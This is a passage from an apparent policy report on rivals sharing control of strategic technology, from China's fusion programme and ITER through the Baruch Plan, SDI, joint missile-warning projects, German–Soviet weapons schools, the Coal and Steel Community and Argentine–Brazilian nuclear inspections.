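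Bécoulet has worked with Chinese colleagues since 1991, so he saw much of this rise himself. He has also received a Chinese state prize for scientific cooperation and was speaking to China's state news agency, just as he told a Russian agency about Russia's importance. He credits the rise to heavy investment, international cooperation and the training of talent together, rather than mainly to ITER. He is most impressed that China has many organisations working to a national strategy.

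### China's next machines

China's main new tokamak is BEST, under construction in Hefei. Workers began assembling it in May 2025 and were then due to finish in late 2027. It will burn deuterium and tritium and is meant to produce more fusion power than its heating systems put in. Even if it is finished several years late, it could reach that goal before ITER starts using the same fuel in 2039. A larger demonstration reactor is to follow in the 2030s. Evroux notes that China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 makes fusion a priority industry.

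| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next large machine | BEST, planned for 2027 | SPARC, a private tokamak planned for 2027 | ITER, with full operation from 2039 |
| Target for electricity | About 2030 | Early 2030s, by private companies | 2034, in a Commission proposal |
| Public money | No official total; one estimate is $1.5 billion a year | €681 million in 2025, plus €589 million for laser fusion | €6.7 billion proposed for 2028–2034, including ITER |
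| Share of private investment | 34% | 53% | 5% |

Jean Paul Allain, then head of the US Energy Department's fusion office, gave the estimate of Chinese spending to The Wall Street Journal in 2024. It is about twice what the United States spends on its fusion energy programme, but close to the American total if laser fusion is included. The European proposal comes to roughly €950 million a year, but less than that would go to fusion because the money also has to cover training and nuclear research.

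The distinction between public and private money means little in China. China National Nuclear Corporation and other state investors set up a fusion company in Shanghai in July 2025 with 15 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) of capital. According to Evroux, the average investment in the EU is about a thirtieth of the Chinese average, which suggests that Chinese money goes to a few very large ventures, most of them probably state-backed.

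All the electricity targets are ambitious, and China's money and construction sites are better evidence of its position than its promised dates.

### How much did membership matter?

China advanced quickly in fusion as a member of ITER and in human spaceflight without joining the International Space Station. The obvious common cause is growth at home. Chinese spending on research and development rose from about 90 billion yuan in 2000 to about 3.6 trillion in 2024, a 40-fold increase before adjusting for inflation. The same universities and heavy industries served both programmes.

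China's fusion programme was also under way before ITER could have helped it much. In the early 1990s the Hefei institute took over a superconducting tokamak from the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow and rebuilt it. The government approved its successor, EAST, in 1998, five years before China joined the ITER negotiations. EAST made its first plasma in September 2006, two months before the members signed the ITER treaty. The most important early foreign help came from a direct deal with Russian scientists.

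ITER membership alone cannot produce a rise in fusion like China's. India has paid the same share of ITER's construction as China and has the same rights to its results, but it has not become a leader in fusion. Russia led the field in the 1960s and has lost ground while inside the project. Membership may still have helped China, which already had the money and factories to use what it learned. Such an effect would most likely appear in the work on magnets and assembly.

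The two fields also differed from the start. Fusion scientists had published most of their work on tokamaks since 1958, whereas a rocket that carries a crew shares much of its technology with a missile. The United States had less to lose by letting China into ITER than into the space station, so even a clear difference in outcomes would not have shown that including China was safe or that excluding it worked. A government worried about relative gains could reasonably have made both choices.

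China's inclusion in ITER gave the other members Chinese parts and labour for their reactor, and it lets their engineers see how good the work is. CNN reports that in space, Chinese secrecy makes it hard to be sure which country is ahead.

### Evidence that could settle more of it

Supplier records would be the most useful evidence. Researchers could compare Chinese companies that won ITER contracts with similar ones that did not, and check whether the winners then filed more patents or supplied more of BEST. Paolo Castelnovo and other economists published a similar study of CERN's Large Hadron Collider in 2018, and found that its high-technology suppliers did more research and became more productive after their first orders. The same result in China would suggest that Chinese industry learned something from ITER, although CERN's suppliers were mostly European firms without the support of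 a national fusion drive.

Staff records would also help. If the engineers who assembled ITER now hold the senior posts at BEST, membership probably gave China skills that don't show up in patents. For the space station, the equivalent would be a record of which parts China tried to buy abroad before 1999, which ones it then had to develop itself, and how long that took.

No known published study has traced these effects for China in either project. Nikkei reported in 2023 that China topped a global ranking of fusion patents filed since 2011, but the ranking cannot show how many of those patents China would have filed without ITER.

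## Failed offers to share nuclear and missile-defence technology

Washington and Moscow also discussed sharing technology that mattered much more to the military balance than fusion reactors or space stations, including atomic energy, missile defence and the satellites that warn of an attack. None of these plans produced a working joint system.

| Plan | What the sides would have shared | Who would have commanded it | Where it stopped |
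|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Uranium, dangerous plants and, in the end, bomb research | A new international authority | The Soviet Union abstained and kept its veto in reserve |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985–86 | Results of American missile-defence research | Never settled | Gorbachev did not believe the offer, and the talks broke down over testing |
| Launch-data centre, 1998–2000 | Warnings of missile launches | Each side, its own sensors and weapons | Disputes over tax and liability |
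| RAMOS satellites, early 1990s to 2004 | Two satellites and their data | Either side could end the project | The Pentagon cancelled it |
| NATO–Russia missile defence, 2010–11 | The defence of Europe against missiles | Each side, its own sector (Russian plan) or its own system (NATO plan) | NATO refused to rely on Russia for its defence |

### 1946: an authority to own the dangerous plants

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world might control them. The committee gave the work to five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, supplied the central idea.

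*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) first considers inspection and concludes that it could not work alone. Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share most of the steps from uranium ore to finished material, so an inspector would have to judge a government's intentions as well as its equipment. The report estimates that a single plant enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take such dreary jobs, and thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would fail to recognise a new kind of plant.

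Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Eventually, it would also be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Countries could keep research reactors and some power stations under licence. The power stations would burn "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be hard to use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that such fuel is not technically possible, so the licensed power stations would have been riskier than the plan assumed.

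International ownership would have made cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority were allowed to enrich uranium, anyone else's enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its owner claimed to use it for. The Authority would also have spread its plants across several countries. A government could still have seized the plants on its own soil, but other governments would have seen it happen and could have taken over the plants on theirs.

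This proposal would have fully shared control, going further than ITER, because no government would have been allowed to keep its own dangerous nuclear plants.

### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but wanted to leave more of the mining and refining to private industry. His main addition was penalties for violations. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

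In his speech of 14 June 1946 (reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch asked for penalties as immediate and certain as possible. The UN Charter lets any of the five great powers veto punishment by the Security Council, and he wanted to deny that veto to any state that broke its atomic promises. He warned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

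Baruch also said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Acheson's committee had described roughly this order for transferring materials and plants, although it left open when bomb-making would stop.

| Stage | What the Soviet Union would give up | What the United States would give up |
|---|---|---|
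| Uranium and thorium | Secrecy about its ore, and its closed territory | Secrecy about its own ore, and some theoretical knowledge |
| Production plants | The right to build its own | Its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford |
| Explosives | The right to develop a bomb | Its bombs and the Los Alamos laboratory |

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, attacked this order in September 1946. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its uranium, and the plan required it to show both at once. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked away after the first stage with little to lose. They overstate the imbalance when they write that Washington would not have reciprocated at that stage, since the survey would have covered American ore too. But Wallace's main objection was sound, because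 if the plan had collapsed after the survey, the United States would still have had its bombs and would have known where the Soviet mines were.

The consultants had reassured American readers on this point, writing that the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the effort failed during the transition. The government sold their report to the public for 20 cents, so Soviet diplomats could read it too.

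### Gromyko's reply and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months, with measures to check compliance to follow later. Each government was asking the other to take the greater risk first. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without a reliable way of finding out whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* quotes Truman's refusal to "throw away our gun" before he could be sure that nobody else was arming.

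The Soviet side softened its position on inspection over the next six months, although the Department of Energy's history claims that neither side showed any inclination to change its position. At the end of July Gromyko still called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Molotov then proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved this on 9 November, as cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show. By December Gromyko also accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but he still insisted on the veto over punishment.

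The commission voted on 30 December 1946. Ten members approved a report that contained Baruch's main points, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In a newspaper report from that day, Kihss (1946) called the result a triumph for the American plan. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

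The lopsided vote also helps explain why Moscow insisted on keeping the veto. Most UN members were closer to the United States, so a body that decided by majority would often have decided against the Soviet Union.

### Was the American offer sincere?

The consultants almost certainly meant what they wrote. Zaidi and Dafoe find strong evidence that the consultants believed their plan could work, and the plan would have ended the American monopoly.

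Historians now think that Baruch had little or no commitment to international control, and by mid-1946 the Truman administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Many officials also thought they had plenty of time before the Soviets built a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need about 20 years. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted in 1944 that the American lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Their estimate was much closer, but officials who believed Groves had little reason to bargain away the bomb.

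Baruch also staked the negotiation on a point of doubtful value. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all argued that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could act without the Security Council and even go to war. The report the commission approved recognised that a grave violation might justify self-defence. The evidence does not show whether Baruch misjudged the issue or wanted a demand that Moscow would refuse.

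Stalin probably would not have accepted a fairer plan either. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides in private that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

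This evidence does not rule out a deal, because nobody offered Stalin one in which the United States stopped making bombs early. He could refuse the American plan with little harm to himself because he could point to real faults in it.

### 1985–86: Reagan offers to share a missile shield

Forty years later the United States made a much vaguer offer. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Reagan announced in 1983, was a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. He had offered to share SDI with the Soviet Union by the time of his Geneva summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in November 1985, where the two leaders also endorsed joint fusion research. Gorbachev didn't find the offer credible, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

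Gorbachev worried that a shield would help its owner to strike first. Even an imperfect shield could make a first strike look survivable. If each side had 1,000 warheads and the American shield stopped 90 per cent of those that reached it, 100 would get through in a full Soviet attack. But if the United States attacked first and destroyed 900 Soviet warheads on the ground, the Soviets could fire only 100 back, and about 10 would get through.

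In theory, sharing the shield could have removed this danger. If both sides had one, most warheads in a first strike would not reach their targets. But both sides would have had to deploy their shields at about the same time, and Reagan promised only to share the results of American research eventually. His offer was a clear case of the commitment problem, because his term would end in January 1989, long before any such system could be ready, and a later president would have had to keep the promise.

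Reagan repeated the offer when he met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*, which relays another newspaper's account, Gorbachev answered, "You don't even share oil and gas technology with us." In December 1981 Reagan had restricted sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union as a sanction over martial law in Poland. Gorbachev's doubt was reasonable, since a government that restricted these sales was unlikely to share its most advanced weapons research.

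The talks broke down over restrictions on SDI, not over sharing it. Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within ten years, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. Gorbachev insisted that SDI stay in the laboratory during that time. In the last American proposal, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), both countries would promise for ten years not to leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but could continue any research, development and testing it allowed. The Americans believed the treaty allowed more than laboratory work, and neither man gave way.

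Gorbachev's distrust of Reagan's promise to share missile-defence technology was probably one cause of the failure to reach agreement at Reykjavik. If he had believed the promise, he would have had less reason to insist that testing be confined to the laboratory, though he might still have feared weapons in space.

Reagan may well have been sincere about sharing missile-defence technology, since he made the offer in private as well as in public, but it had practical problems. A state that knows exactly how a shield works also knows how to get past it, so the American military had good reason to keep the best parts secret. It was also unclear who would command a shared shield. The simplest reading is that each country would have run its own, in which case the United States would have been transferring a large amount of technology rather than sharing control.

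### The launch-data centre that never opened

After the Cold War, the American and Russian governments tried something more modest. In January 1995 the Russian military briefly mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American missile. Russia's network of warning satellites was also decaying, which might have made another false alarm harder to identify as one.

At a Moscow summit in September 1998, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share information about missile launches. According to Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, officials had done little to prepare the agreement and left the essential details for later. On 4 June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a fuller agreement to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Its text, in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe*, covers space rockets as well as ballistic missiles.

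Fox News reported in 2001 that about three dozen American and Russian officers would work there together. Each country would supply data from its own warning system, including the time and place of a launch and the missile's type, direction and likely landing point. In a case like the Norwegian one, Russian officers could have compared their radar data with American data showing a single rocket that posed no threat to Russia.

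Neither side would have gained any say over the other's satellites or weapons. Each could hide where its data came from and make the data less precise for security, according to Cole (2000), in *Strategic Weapons*. This would have protected secrets but made the centre less useful. Under any design, an American assurance that no attack was under way would have been hardest for Russia to believe when it feared one, so the centre would have worked best for launches by third countries and for scientific rockets.

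The two governments had chosen a former kindergarten near Moscow as the site. Work stalled because Russian officials wanted the American contractors renovating it to pay import duties and taxes, and because the two sides could not agree on who would be liable for damage. The Arms Control Association's *Fire Shuts Down Russian Early-Warning System* describes this dispute alongside a 2001 fire that temporarily cut Russia's contact with its warning satellites, the kind of gap the centre could have helped to cover. The project also lost momentum when George W. Bush succeeded Clinton and began to review American policy on Russia, and the centre never opened.

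### RAMOS: two satellites and no launch

The Russian American Observation Satellites (RAMOS) project would have gone further, because engineers from both countries would have built the hardware together. American and Russian teams worked on it for more than a decade. Drew Ex Machina's *Memories of Project RAMOS (Russian American Observation Satellites) 1991* (2023), an account by a member of the American team, describes their plan for two Russian-built satellites that would carry instruments from both countries and observe the same clouds and other atmospheric features from two angles.

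The two views would have given a three-dimensional picture in infrared, visible and ultraviolet light. Such pictures help the designers of warning satellites, which have to distinguish a rocket's heat from sunlight reflected off a cloud. FlightGlobal described RAMOS as a $344 million early-warning project that might lead to a joint anti-missile system. It reported that the American missile-defence agency called the project its most significant cooperation with Russia up to then.

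RAMOS needed continued support from both governments. American officials said they would not carry on without Russian approval, according to Aviation Week's *RAMOS dead without Russian support*. The launch later slipped from 2005 to 2006 because Congress cut funding and talks on an agreement between the two governments were slow, according to Aviation Week's *RAMOS satellite launch delayed, DOD says*.

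In February 2004 the Pentagon confirmed that it planned to cancel RAMOS. By then the project had cost $120 million, according to Drew Ex Machina's *RAMOS*. The Pentagon promised to look for another joint project with Russia, but its budget request for 2006 contained none. Representative Curt Weldon, a senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told SpaceNews that he found this "very troubling".

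RAMOS appears to have been a low priority for Washington. According to the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Sensors*, the project got $25.8 million in 2003, about a tenth of the $250 million the agency spent on its own missile-tracking satellites. The United States had also left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in June 2002 and was building a national system that did not depend on Russian help.

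### 2010–11: one shield in sectors or two linked shields

NATO and Russia discussed missile defence again at their Lisbon summit in November 2010 and agreed to assess missile threats together. They also agreed to resume the joint exercises they had suspended after Russia's 2008 war with Georgia. They ordered a joint study of how to cooperate, with a progress report due in June 2011, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Approves Expanded Missile Defense*.

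According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NATO-Russia Disputes and Cooperation on Missile Defense*, President Dmitry Medvedev suggested at the summit dividing the defence of Europe into sectors. Russia would shoot down missiles that came from the south-east, in effect from Iran. NATO would then not need defences in that part of Europe, where Russia feared they might work against its own missiles. But Dmitry Rogozin, then Russia's ambassador to NATO, said within a week that Medvedev had "made no concrete proposal", AFP's *Russia made no missile defence offer to NATO* (2010) reported.

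NATO wanted two separate systems that would exchange information. If a missile fired from the Middle East at a NATO country flew through the Russian sector, Medvedev's plan would require a Russian commander to track it and fire the interceptor. If the commander hesitated, the country under attack might have no defence of its own in the right place. Under NATO's plan, a NATO commander would decide whether to fire, with the help of Russian radar data.

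Under this report's definitions, Medvedev's plan was a form of divided control, in which each side would depend on the other for its safety. NATO's plan kept two complete systems that would only exchange information. Neither plan amounted to shared control.

In June 2011 NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, rejected the sector plan. He said in a speech quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2012) that the alliance could not "outsource our collective defense obligations to non-NATO members". Some eastern European members had joined NATO largely for protection against Russia, and under the plan they would have had to rely on Russia to stop a missile.

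Russia also asked for legal guarantees that NATO's system would not be directed against it. Rasmussen replied that it would be hard for 29 countries to agree on such guarantees and ratify them, according to AFP's *NATO chief rejects Russia's missile defence proposal* (2011). It would have been difficult, but a binding promise would also have limited what NATO could build later. The two sides also disagreed about what they were defending against. Russia had refused to name Iran as a source of missile threats, the International Relations and Security Network reported.

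On 4 July 2011 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia and NATO could not agree on the sectoral missile-defence plan, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia admits no chance of sectoral missile defense with NATO* (2011). NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

Medvedev's proposal for joint missile defence with NATO might have caused him trouble at home if NATO had accepted it. *Epilogue on joint missile defense*, in Russia in Global Affairs, calls the proposal bolder than anything the Kremlin had considered even in the friendly early 1990s. It predicts strong resistance from Russians who still saw NATO as a threat, and suggests that neither side was ready to give up sovereignty.

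### Sequence, secrecy, command and liability

The order of concessions is hardest to agree on when one side cannot take back what it gives. A country that has kept its plants and staff can rebuild a bomb it gave up, but once it has told a rival where a mine is, it cannot withdraw that information. Smaller steps reduce the risk but do not remove it. The launch-data centre avoided the problem because both countries would have sent their data at the same time and could have stopped at any time.

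Secrecy creates a related difficulty. In 1946, inspection close enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them how weak the Soviet programme was and where to bomb it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given Washington enough information without seeming a mortal threat to Moscow. Governments that share only data can make it less precise, though this also makes it less useful.

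The main obstacle to sharing missile defence in 2011 was deciding who would command it. A ballistic missile crosses Europe in minutes, too fast for two governments to consult, so someone must already have the authority to fire interceptors. Under the Baruch Plan there would have been more time to consult, because building a bomb takes months, but punishing a violator still raised the question of who had the authority to order it.

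Liability and tax seem trivial compared with these questions. The space station treaty, from the same year as the first launch-data agreement, already included a waiver of claims, so the two countries knew how to write such rules when both wanted a project to go ahead.

The Baruch Plan, the offer to share SDI and the sector plan would all have failed even if lawyers had settled every legal detail and money had been no problem. Stalin wanted a bomb and the Americans would not disarm first, Gorbachev did not trust the SDI offer, and NATO would not hand over part of its defence. These were failures of principle rather than administration, even though the argument over guarantees in 2011 looked like a dispute about legal wording.

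The data centre and RAMOS might well have gone ahead. Neither would have given either country a say over the other's weapons, and both governments had accepted the basic idea. Both projects failed over administrative problems, but those problems probably don't explain everything. A president who badly wanted the centre could have pushed officials to settle a tax bill on a former kindergarten, and RAMOS was a small item in a large budget. Because little was at stake, both sides could accept the projects but also easily neglect them.

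Administrative failures are easier to prevent. Clinton and Yeltsin announced that their countries would share launch data before their officials had worked out how to do it, and nearly three years later the two countries were still arguing about taxes and liability. If they had settled those terms before signing, they either could have opened the data-sharing centre or would have learned much sooner that one of them did not want it enough.

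## The closest cases to shared control of decisive technology

Four arrangements seem to contradict the claim that rivals share only projects in which little is at stake, although the failed plans for atomic energy and missile defence are consistent with it. Germany and the Soviet Union developed aircraft, tanks and poison gas together in the 1920s. France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority in 1951. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s, and Russia sold uranium from its warheads to the United States for two decades.

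### German and Soviet weapons schools

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and barred it from having military aircraft, tanks, submarines or chemical weapons. Soviet Russia had land that Allied inspectors could not reach, but civil war had wrecked its arms industry. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army (the Reichswehr) until 1926, wanted to move the banned weapons work to Russia. Leon Trotsky, the head of the Red Army, wanted German engineers and money.

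They began with factories. Soviet negotiators worked on 255 agreements with German firms between 1921 and 1933, according to the historian Ian Johnson, in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*. Many of the ventures lost money. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed part of the arms trade, and the scandal brought down the German government. The two armies paused briefly and then expanded their work at three sites in Russia:

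- **Lipetsk** was an airfield south of Moscow that the Germans leased from 1925. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers worked there over the years. In return, the Soviet air force could examine all the technology on the base and train its own men beside the Germans.
- **Kama**, a tank school at Kazan on the Volga, opened in 1929. It taught more than 200 Soviet and German students, and engineers from Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall tested new designs there.
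- **Tomka** was a chemical weapons range near the Volga. The two sides had first sprayed gas from aircraft at a site on the edge of Moscow, but their aim was poor enough that they moved.

This was joint weapons development by governments with good reason to distrust each other. The Soviet leadership had supported plans for a communist rising in Germany in 1923, and German officers had put down earlier risings with great violence. Both sides gained a lot. A Soviet report listed what the Red Army's tanks had taken from Kama, including a Krupp suspension, welded hulls and gun sights. The Germans copied the three-man turret of the Soviet T-28, which let a crew fire much faster. *Sowing the Wind*, an earlier article by Johnson in War on the Rocks, adds that the Germans got the ideas for paratroopers and dive bombers from the Soviet air force. The Soviets stole German blueprints when they thought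 their partners were holding back.

In June 1941 each army used these gains against the other. Men from Lipetsk had formed the core of the German air force that bombed Soviet cities on the first morning of the invasion. Lessons from Kama had helped shape the T-34, the main Soviet tank of the war. The gas work mattered less, although by 1931 German scientists and engineers were managing about half of Soviet chemical weapons production. The trials convinced German commanders that gas did not suit fast-moving warfare, and neither side used it on any significant scale.

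It is harder to say how much the schools changed the balance of power, but a plausible estimate is that they saved Germany a few years, which was still a great deal for a country that rearmed between 1933 and 1939. Germany began its Panzer III and IV tanks, and most of the aircraft it flew in 1941, after the schools had closed, and it also had secret arms work under way in Sweden and the Netherlands. Johnson's claim in the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance* that without the schools Germany "wouldn't have had modern tanks or planes at all" is therefore too strong. Realnoe Vremya's *Main Wehrmacht's tank became bogged down near Kazan* disputes the popular saying that the Soviet Union forged the Nazi sword.

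The best reason to exclude the schools is that Germany and the Soviet Union were not planning to fight each other at the time. Both hated Poland, which had taken land from each of them, and its ally France. In a 1922 memorandum, Seeckt wrote that Poland's existence was intolerable and that it would disappear through its own weakness and through Russia, with German help. The memorandum appears in the editor's introduction to *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* (1953), a memoir by the German air officer Speidel. Students at the joint schools dressed their target dummies in Polish uniforms. Snidal found that worries about relative gains fade when there are more than two competitors, which fits this case well because a stronger German army was a bigger problem for Warsaw than for Moscow.

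The two armies did not share control either. Each kept command of its own men and weapons, and neither needed the other's permission to use what it had learned. Korrell's *Albatros- und Heinkel-Flugzeuge bei der Fliegerschule der Reichswehr in Lipezk* (2007) reports that the Red Army opened its own flying school at Lipetsk when the Germans left in October 1933. Equipment the Germans left at Kama helped start a Soviet tank school. The arrangement was structured as an exchange, like Apollo–Soyuz, though the two sides exchanged far more dangerous things.

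Johnson concludes that a shared enemy was the main force behind the cooperation. Later events mostly support this. Germany and the Soviet Union renewed their military ties in August 1939 and divided Poland within weeks. The fall of France in June 1940 removed much of their common interest, and that December Hitler ordered preparations to invade the Soviet Union. But a shared enemy does not explain why the schools closed in 1933, when Poland still existed. Hitler shut them because he disliked the Soviet Union and no longer felt he had to hide German rearmament. The partnership therefore depended on Germany's need for a place to rearm in secret as well as on shared hostility to Poland.

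### The European Coal and Steel Community

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting all French and German coal and steel production under a common authority. He said this would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined France and West Germany in signing the Treaty of Paris on 18 April 1951, and it took effect in July 1952. Jean Monnet, the French planner who had devised the scheme, was the first president of its executive, the High Authority.

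The High Authority had nine members, with no more than two from any country. They decided by majority, and the treaty forbade them to take instructions from any government. They had these main powers over mines and steelworks:

- **Money.** They could tax coal and steel output at up to 1 per cent of its average value, without asking a national parliament.
- **Prices.** Firms had to publish their prices and could not charge foreign buyers more than domestic ones for a comparable sale. The High Authority could also set maximum and minimum prices.
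- **Investment.** Firms had to report large projects in advance if told to. If a project would need subsidies or protection to survive, the High Authority could stop the firm from borrowing to pay for it.
- **Mergers and cartels.** Large mergers needed its approval, and it could break up agreements to fix prices or divide markets.
- **Emergencies.** With the agreement of the Council, where the governments sat, it could limit production during a glut. It could also share out supplies during a shortage.

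Suppose a steelmaker in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, charged a French carmaker more than a German one for the same steel. The High Authority could demand the firm's records and fine it. The firm could appeal to the Community's court in Luxembourg, but not to a German court. If it lost and refused to pay, German officials would have to collect the money, even if their government sided with the firm.

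The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had more power over what each country already owned than any other joint body in this section. It regulated entire industries that had armed France and Germany in two world wars, whereas ITER's Council directs one new machine. By Miller's dates, the Community is also a clear case of rivals placing something vital under shared control.

But West Germany was hardly France's military competitor when it signed the treaty. It was defeated and divided, with foreign troops on its soil and no army, and the Western Allies still supervised its foreign policy. They had also limited its steel output to 11.1 million tonnes a year, and since 1949 an international authority had decided how much Ruhr coal and steel had to be exported. West Germany gained control by joining the Community, because it replaced outside supervision with rules that also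 bound France.

France was about to lose the controls it had over German industry. Monnet warned Schuman in early May 1950 that the Germans wanted to raise their steel output to 14 million tonnes. He expected France to refuse, the Americans to insist and France to give way. A joint authority would let France keep some influence over the Ruhr and secure the coal its steelworks needed. France therefore gave up some control over its own industry in return for influence over German industry that might last.

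#### Defeat, the American guarantee and the Soviet threat

Germany's defeat in the Second World War made the bargain possible by giving France something to trade. But defeat alone cannot have been enough. Germany had also lost the First World War, French troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, and Allied inspectors stayed in Germany until early 1927, yet no joint authority over coal and steel followed.

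American protection was probably the most important difference. In March 1919 the United States and Britain offered France a security guarantee, as Johnson recounts, but the offer lapsed when the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. After 1949 France had an American promise of defence through NATO, and American troops were in Germany. If West Germany broke its promises, France would not have to face it alone. That protection eased the commitment problem in a way the Community's fines could not. American officials also pushed the deal through, above all by pressing West Germany to break up the Ruhr's coal and steel combines before it signed.

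The Soviet threat mattered mostly because it led the United States to want a strong West Germany. Its direct effect is less clear. Schuman made his proposal six weeks before the Korean War began, so the war did not prompt it. The war may have made the negotiations harder, since the United States now wanted German soldiers and West Germany could expect to regain its freedom anyway.

Two later events show how much control governments were willing to share. France had accepted shared control of steel, but in August 1954 its parliament blocked a treaty for a European army that would have put French and German troops under joint institutions. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, the High Authority asked to limit production. The Council refused, using the veto that governments had kept over the Authority's strongest emergency powers.

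Coal and steel were also less decisive than they had been in 1914 or 1939. A state still needed steel to fight a long war, but the United States and the Soviet Union both had atomic bombs by 1951, and the High Authority controlled neither bomb programme. The treaty also did not physically prevent a state from using steelworks for war. The owners kept their mills, and a government prepared to break the treaty could have seized those on its own territory. Other governments would probably have noticed early, because the High Authority collected figures on output and investment.

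### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina revealed in November 1983 that it had secretly built a uranium enrichment plant, and Brazil announced in 1987 that it had mastered enrichment too. Both governments said their work was peaceful, but neither had put all of it under international inspection. On 18 July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, the agreement also bans the two countries from receiving, storing or possessing nuclear weapons in any form.

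ABACC checks all nuclear material in all nuclear activities in both countries. Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones. Most of them normally work for nuclear bodies at home, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions. An inspection works roughly like this:

1. The plant records every batch of uranium that enters, leaves or changes form. The national nuclear authority turns these records into reports and sends them to ABACC in Rio de Janeiro.
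2. Inspectors from the other country compare the plant's records with the reports. *ABACC's Records Auditing Procedures* (1997) sets out a standard method and forms for this, based on almost three years of inspections.
3. They count and weigh containers, take samples, and measure the radiation that uranium gives off, to confirm that each container holds what its label says. Seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.
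4. ABACC works out whether anything is missing. Suppose a plant began the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, received 400 and shipped out 350. It should have 1,050 left. If inspectors find 1,048, the gap is 2 kilograms. That is no cause for alarm if the measurements are accurate only to within 5 kilograms, but it needs explaining if they are accurate to within half a kilogram.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has checked the same material as ABACC since a four-way agreement took effect in March 1994. The two agencies often work together. ABACC describes a three-day course in which nine of its Argentine inspectors practised joint audits on simulated accounts.

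If only one of the two countries had built a nuclear bomb, the other would have been in real danger. Yet each let the other's specialists into the plants that could have made the material for one. The United States and the Soviet Union never gave each other such complete accounts of their nuclear material, even when relations were at their best during the Cold War.

Still, this is mutual inspection rather than shared control. An Argentine inspector cannot shut down Brazil's enrichment plant or tell its operators how far to enrich. If Brazil broke the agreement, Argentina could suspend or end it and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States, but Brazil would still have the plant. Inspectors' access is also limited. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the IAEA see its centrifuges in full, saying the design was a trade secret. The inspectors eventually settled for procedures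 that let them check the uranium going in and coming out, which is enough to account for the material but reveals little about how to build the centrifuges.

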